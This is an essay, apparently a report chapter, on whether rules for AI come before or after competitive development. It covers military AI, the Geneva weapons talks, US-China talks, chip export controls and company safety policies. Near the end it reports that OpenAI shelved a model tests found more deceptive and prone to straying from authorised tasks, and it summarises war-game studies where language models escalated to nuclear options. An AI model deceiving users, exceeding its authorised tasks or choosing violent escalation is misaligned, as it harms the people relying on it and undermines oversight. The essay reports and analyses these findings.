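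The experiment also began with a finished invention, so it tested whether an old rule could restrict deployment, not whether the rule would have led engineers to design something else. Even when an old rule applies, it may not help much. Counting XNS towards a quota would not address any new hazard created by its unusual orbit. A very general rule, like ordinary contract law, can precede many technologies without changing any of them.

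### Rivalry and public support for AI rules

An appeal to national advantage barely changed the lawyers' readings. Politicians make the same appeal to voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American officials citing a race with China to justify light regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

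Most Americans seem to want the United States to lead in AI and to keep rules on it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 percent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

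That question did not mention falling behind a rival, but the polling firm Change Research did when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still chose stricter rules, even if this might give China the lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll that September, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because people may find "stricter rules" easier to accept than "slowing down".

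Concern about China also goes together with support for oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 72 percent rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People who worried more about China were no more likely to say that oversight was unnecessary. These correlations cannot show how hearing about a race affects a person's opinion.

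An experiment could show this by giving some people a message about the race and others none. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead varied the proposed rules. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for AI rules with randomly chosen features. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). In five countries people preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Rivalry or the size of the two countries' AI industries might explain that difference.

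An older study, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, did randomise messages about an arms race. Most changed little, though one led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The study measured support for investment and cooperation, so it too does not show whether talk of a race weakens support for rules.

The largest shift in the recent surveys concerns weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall), from the same Gallup research, reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Americans may be more persuaded by a rival that already has a weapon than by one that might overtake the United States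 in AI generally.

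## Military AI since 2012

The United States had rules for autonomous weapons before most of the AI that now guides them existed. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each strike. In some cases, it may be enough for an officer to decide where to activate the weapon and for how long.

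The main constraint is that senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The treaties on gas shells, bullets and blinding lasers did not apply at such an early stage.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from the review. So are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attack, as long as they do not select people as targets. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can track and shoot down missiles by itself, fits the second exemption and entered American service in 1980. Officials therefore based part of their idea of acceptable autonomy on weapons they already had, much as the blinding-laser protocol followed distinctions that the Pentagon had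 already drawn.

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed a revised directive on 25 January 2023. It kept the standard of human judgement and the two reviews, and added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews. Seven months later Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The timing suggests that officials saw the directive more as a route to approval than as an obstacle. It is hard to establish whether the directive ever changed a design, because the reviews are not public.

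The 2023 text was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in a contract with the Pentagon. A month earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. No statute requires the standard of "appropriate" judgement, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats took up autonomous weapons a year after the Pentagon did. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to discuss them. They held a first informal meeting in May 2014, and a formal group of government experts began work in November 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told the experts to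 "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The main military powers took different positions on autonomous weapons. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once activated and that could learn to exceed their instructions. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution on the need to address autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. By November 2025 the United States had joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.

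The experts' work led up to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is specific about which words changed.

| Stage | What the draft would have had states do |
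|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
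| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. According to Løvold, it reportedly objected in the last hours to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which is almost identical to the start of the convention's full title. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

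Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a dispute over whether existing law is enough. Russia contended that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names Israel as another opponent.

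The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only then whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument rather than the instrument itself. But states that oppose a treaty kept their veto over whether there will be one. Canfil's experiment suggests that lawyers will extend the general wording of older rules to new weapons, but in this case that wording has given opponents a reason to refuse a specific rule.

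### AI in recent wars

Armies deployed new weapons before the talks had finished. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion or killed anyone.

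In the war in Ukraine, both sides use drones whose software keeps them on course for a target after jamming cuts the radio link. A pilot usually picks the target, and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Jamming gave both armies a strong reason to automate this step, so competition on the battlefield directly caused the change.

Software that recommends targets to people has spread too. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in images from drones and satellites. An American official told Bloomberg that it had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

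In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, and that checks had found the system wrong in roughly a tenth of cases, which would mean about 3,700 errors in a list of 37,000. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

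Such a system is not an autonomous weapon under the American directive or the usual definition in Geneva, because a person approves each target. The Jurist article quotes UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's 2012 definition is similar. A treaty based on the UN definition might restrict a drone that finishes its flight on its own but not software that proposes thousands of targets.

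| Year | Rules and talks | Development and use |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Directive 3000.09 | Automatic ship and air defences already decades old |
| 2014 | First UN meeting on autonomous weapons | |
| 2017 | First meeting of the UN expert group | Project Maven begins |
| 2019–20 | Eleven non-binding principles | Attack drones in Libya |
| 2023 | Revised directive; General Assembly resolution | Replicator announced |
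| 2024 | Expert talks continue | Maven helps select targets in Iraq and Syria; reports on Lavender |
| 2026 | States agree to "elaborate" an instrument | Weapons using AI in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Mills |

On Renic's scale, a treaty in 2028 would come *in media res* at the earliest, too late to be ex ante. For some functions, such as automatic air defence, it would come long after wide use began.

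### Norms that come from practice

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international norms, argued in a 2018 article in the *Review of International Studies* that armies set norms for autonomous weapons by developing and using them, whether or not diplomats agree on any. Scholars tend to look for norms where people debate them openly, such as in conferences and courts. Bode and Huelss added "procedural norms", standards of appropriate conduct that grow out of routine work.

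In air defence, for example, engineers automate part of an operator's job because missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Instead of choosing targets, the operator supervises a machine that chooses them, with perhaps a few seconds to overrule it. Militaries then teach this in training and manuals as the normal way to do the job. When diplomats later ask how much human control is acceptable, governments already have such systems in service and resist any rule that would make them illegal.

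Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems in a 2021 study and found that operators often had a minimal role in specific decisions to fire. One such system, the American Patriot, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The armed forces changed some procedures but kept the Patriot in service.

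This is good evidence that practice changed what operators do. It is weaker evidence about norms, because people can do something routinely without judging it acceptable. Directive 3000.09 is better evidence about norms. It exempts defensive systems of this kind from its special review, so officials wrote an existing practice into a rule as acceptable.

The influence on other governments is less certain. Belgium has frigates with automatic defensive guns, yet it helped lead the campaign for a binding protocol. Bode and Huelss could reply that the protocol's supporters mostly want to regulate such guns rather than ban them, so the practice has still narrowed what anyone proposes. Russia and the United States oppose the protocol, which also fits the argument, but both would have reason to keep their options open even if neither had used an automated weapon. Using a weapon can also turn people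 against it, as happened with landmines. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing what governments said about human control before and after they acquired particular systems.

If Bode and Huelss are right, militaries create norms for AI in the course of deploying it, and later written rules would incorporate those norms. Governance of military AI would then neither simply precede competitive development nor simply follow from it.

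### Limits set by companies

Companies wrote some of the most specific limits on military AI, usually before governments did. Google was an early contractor on Project Maven. In spring 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter objecting to the work. Google said in June that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

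Google's pledge changed what it built but had little effect on the Pentagon's supply, because other contractors took over the work. Maven was helping to select targets six years later. One company's limit works only if the customer can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere. A single lab that slows down faces much the same problem in the race models.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a company post, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses in January 2024. Google's stated reason may not be the real one, and both companies also stood to gain military customers. Still, Google's explanation is unusually direct evidence that competition led a company to remove a rule, and a history that covers only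 the introduction of rules would miss it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. The company's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to allow any lawful use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either excluded use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

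On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

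OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump acted. The contract language it published cited Directive 3000.09 and barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. As written, this limit depends largely on a directive that the Pentagon can revise, whereas Anthropic's similar-sounding limit would have applied whatever the government decided.

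Both sides said they did not want Claude to run autonomous weapons at the time, so the dispute was about a future capability and who should set the rule for it. Anthropic's rule came before the use it prohibited. The government treated that rule as a commercial term and used its power as a customer to try to remove it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement came before any known attempt to hand that decision to a machine. It required no change in American policy, because the United States' 2022 nuclear policy already required a person in the loop. It added a public commitment by China but no means of checking it.

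The next agreement came in September 2026. At trade talks in New York, American officials proposed a dialogue with a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi then met at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that followed, which match almost word for word. Both statements announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

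Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that senior US and Chinese officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

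Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That account mentions no agreement on military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced one on American television the day after the meeting. Neither account describes a separate session of the new dialogue, so the promise of an exchange by November was kept only if the leaders' conversation counts as one.

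The content of the November understanding is just as uncertain. Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first statement, read literally, would prohibit a Phalanx gun from firing on its own, which it has been able to do since 1980. The second would permit nearly everything armies now do, including the use of Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

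Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips that Monday. The two governments evidently think they can compete over capabilities while agreeing on some kinds of conduct, which is roughly what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the "dead zone".

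Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They include no enforcement or verification, and they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The best-known Cold War example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

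Lonergan's classification is convincing for the September agreement. It also helps explain why the two countries reached the agreement so quickly. Both see AI as central to their rivalry, but both also worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons, and a channel for warnings addresses that worry without limiting their competition. Lonergan notes that China also worries about risks to Communist Party rule. The November understanding is harder to classify. A promise never to start a major operation without a person involved would limit the use of a weapon, and some definitions of arms control include such limits. But if the promise is voluntary, unwritten and impossible to check, it will work much like a confidence-building measure.

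The hotline comparison also has a limit. In 1963 each government controlled its own missiles and would have known if it had launched one. An AI incident may begin inside a private company, or with a model that anyone can download, so a government may not notice it in time to send a prompt warning.

### Whether to go further

Some American defence analysts think that even this diplomacy is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would want limits on AI for two reasons. First, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States. They cite Germany under the Versailles treaty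 and the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control as precedents for cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that arms control methods do not suit AI. Inspectors can count missiles and compare the total with a cap, but an AI model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email or designing part of a protein with "no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these can be inspected or capped. They disclose in a footnote that Claude wrote most of the part of the article containing this argument, and that they edited it. They add that President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, ended up helping some countries' weapons programmes.

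The argument about verification is strong for trained models, which people can copy in moments, but weaker for hardware. Dodge and Hochberg themselves recommend holding China back through "chokepoints" such as chip-making tools and electricity generation. If a government can track those tools well enough to deny them to a rival, inspectors could probably count at least some of them. A count would show how much computing power a country had but not how it was used, so it might support a cap on computing power but would be useless for a ban on military use.

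Their account of Chinese motives also fits the recent talks poorly. The United States, which they consider ahead, proposed the September dialogue. They might answer that a dialogue is harmless compared with a treaty, and Lonergan's description of the dialogue would support that answer.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue the opposite in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, though they write for themselves. They argue that arms control reduced the danger of nuclear war because even enemies can gain from the same agreement. In their view, military AI now creates similar dangers, such as unintended escalation, and diplomats and inspectors lack the tools to deal with them, so AI researchers should help build those tools.

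As evidence of the danger, they describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. These were role-playing exercises, and no country is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. The results are a good reason to distrust a language model's advice in a crisis, but they do not show that a treaty would help more than a national rule like Directive 3000.09.

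Fujimoto and Benz concede to the sceptics that private companies lead AI development, that the technology is digital, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", since countries are still working out what they want from AI, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. The United States and China have since begun similar measures.

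The disagreement is largely about whether verification is impossible or only undeveloped. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. To verify compliance with the treaty, engineers built a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and a missile, unlike an AI system, stays in one place long enough to be measured. Fujimoto and Benz hope that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, might eventually help, but say that experts would not yet accept its results as conclusive.

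Dodge and Hochberg mostly argue against limits on AI as a general technology, while Fujimoto and Benz want limits on military applications that threaten public safety or the stability of deterrence. One could accept Dodge and Hochberg's argument and still want a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a rule that doesn't require counting chips.

The leading country might not negotiate even if a reliable detector existed. Bessent told his interviewer that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. In Canfil's theory, a country that believes it is far ahead has little reason to accept limits, however well inspectors could check them.

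## Frontier AI models since 2021

China is behind in AI chips partly because of American rules. The United States began restricting China's access to the best chips in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT showed the public what large AI models could do. Since then, companies have written safety rules for their own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and legislators in Europe, China and the United States have passed laws covering these models. Some of these rules came before the capability they dealt with and others after, and competition later loosened several of them.

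### Chips designed around a limit

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) reports that the department named AI among the uses of such chips and warned that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military applications. The announcement came 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the rule was itself part of the US rivalry with China.

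Officials evidently based the definition of a restricted chip on a product already on sale, the A100 from Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule, which applied only to China, covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip also had to reach a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each. Officials would normally refuse a licence for chips that met both thresholds. The A100, on sale since 2020, had a link speed of exactly 600 and a score of 4,992.

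Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China with the same processing power but a slower link. A similar version of its next chip, the H100, followed in 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Above both limits of 2022 |
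| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Built to comply with the 2022 rule |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Above both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Built to comply with the 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Built to comply with the 2023 rule |

In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition. Export Compliance Daily reports that the department also added a threshold for "performance density", which is the processing score divided by the chip's area, to keep buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Officials said the new threshold would catch the A800 and H800. A lower tier, in which exporters had to notify the government before a sale, began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

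Nvidia would not have built these chips without the rule. It had sold the ordinary A100 in China until 2022 and had no commercial reason to slow it down. As with the cruisers of the 1920s, a limit based on existing equipment became a specification for new designs. The thresholds did not cover memory, so Nvidia was free to improve it. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running models that were already trained.

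### How DeepSeek adapted

The slower link then influenced the design of a frontier model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips. In a 2025 paper, its engineers wrote that they had avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation among several chips, because it was inefficient on the slower links.

V3 consists of many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process each word or piece of a word. Connections between machines were even slower than those inside a machine, so the engineers limited each piece of text to experts on at most four machines. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, which they scheduled to overlap with calculation.

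DeepSeek would probably have used some of these techniques anyway, since every lab wants cheaper training. The decision about tensor parallelism is the best evidence of an effect, because the engineers gave the slow link as their reason. A 2022 rule led to a 2023 chip, which influenced a 2024 model.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri cites DeepSeek as proof that clever algorithms can overcome limits on hardware. Abiri compares a training cost of about $6 million with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but concedes that DeepSeek's full cost was probably much higher. The $6 million covers the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model, not earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a powerful chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so V3's success is weak evidence about the stricter limits that followed.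 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### Where the chip controls stand

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. The government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to grant them that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again in November 2026.

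Both sides of the dispute over chip exports to China want the United States to win the AI race, so that goal does not settle which rule to adopt. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market. It contrasts this with the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

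The controls also depend on enforcement. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, reports that senators from both parties questioned Huang about the smuggling of advanced chips into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he conceded that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Export rules clearly determined what Nvidia designed for China, but it is less certain how far they determined what Chinese labs used.

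### Promises about capabilities nobody had reached

AI companies began writing rules for future models in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety levels loosely based on the containment levels for biological laboratories. The third level was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic did not think it had one yet. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set.

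These were early rules about capabilities, and at least one took effect. In May 2025, 20 months after introducing the rule, Anthropic applied its third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The company added filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. However, eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard so that the protections no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

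Some frameworks also let a developer change its requirements in response to rivals. In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

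Such a clause puts into writing the conditional strategies in the race models. Its weakness is that each company judges for itself whether a rival has been reckless, and two companies with the same clause could each loosen their rules in response to the other.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and withdrew its promise to stop training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were racing ahead. The new version of its policy relied more on published plans and risk reports. It kept a commitment to delay development, but only if the company believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. As with Google's pledge on weapons, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening a rule, and it stood to gain commercially from the change.

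### A model OpenAI did not release

Competitive pressure does not always lead to a release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

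OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure, so the delay is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a release. But a model that deceives its users and strays from its tasks is also a poor product, and the company might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up a popular model because it endangered other people.

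Anthropic's recent delays are closer to governance coming before development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident caused the postponement. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

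Anthropic also promised on 30 November to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times presents the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure to keep pace, but Amodei says the 14 days may increase. The promise is small, but Anthropic made it unilaterally, nine months after citing competition as its reason for dropping another unilateral promise.

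### Laws before and after ChatGPT

Laws on AI are older than most of the models people now argue about, but legislators have revised them as the technology changed.

| Rule | What it came before | What it came after |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | The proposal came before ChatGPT | The final text came after GPT-4 |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 | Chatbots for the Chinese public | Widespread use of recommendation feeds |
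| China's measures on generative AI, in force August 2023 | Public release of most Chinese chatbots | ChatGPT |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Any known catastrophe of the kind it covers | Company safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Any known catastrophe of the kind it covers | SB 53 and company safety frameworks |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. Models with many different uses fitted this scheme badly. Member governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, but left the details for later. After the release, the European Parliament demanded binding duties for the developers of such models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties and preferred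 codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies that were trying to catch up.

Negotiators agreed on binding duties that December. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission said this threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. As with the A100, regulators set the limit just below the most capable product.

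The requirements for high-risk uses were in the original proposal but were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. The Commission gave the lack of technical standards as a reason, alongside a wider effort to make European business more competitive. The EU later delayed the requirements.

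China's first rules covered the algorithms that select content for news and video feeds. They required some companies to register their algorithms with the government, which extended the registry to generative AI in 2023. Abiri reports that the draft measures for generative AI required blanket advance licensing and, unrealistically, that everything a model produced be accurate. The final version, issued in July 2023, dropped both requirements but kept security assessments and political limits on content. Competition probably explains part of the change, since Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest between major powers. But outsiders can't see the government's deliberations, and Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about its motives is circumstantial.

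In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The leading companies already had frameworks, so the law mostly followed what they were doing voluntarily. But now that these practices are required, companies will find them harder to abandon when competition increases.

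New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December is closer to SB 53, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. Hochul signed it even though federal policy was by then based on the race argument. Eight days earlier, Trump had issued an order intended to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state laws, according to the law firm DWT (2025).

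### The June order and the two withdrawn models

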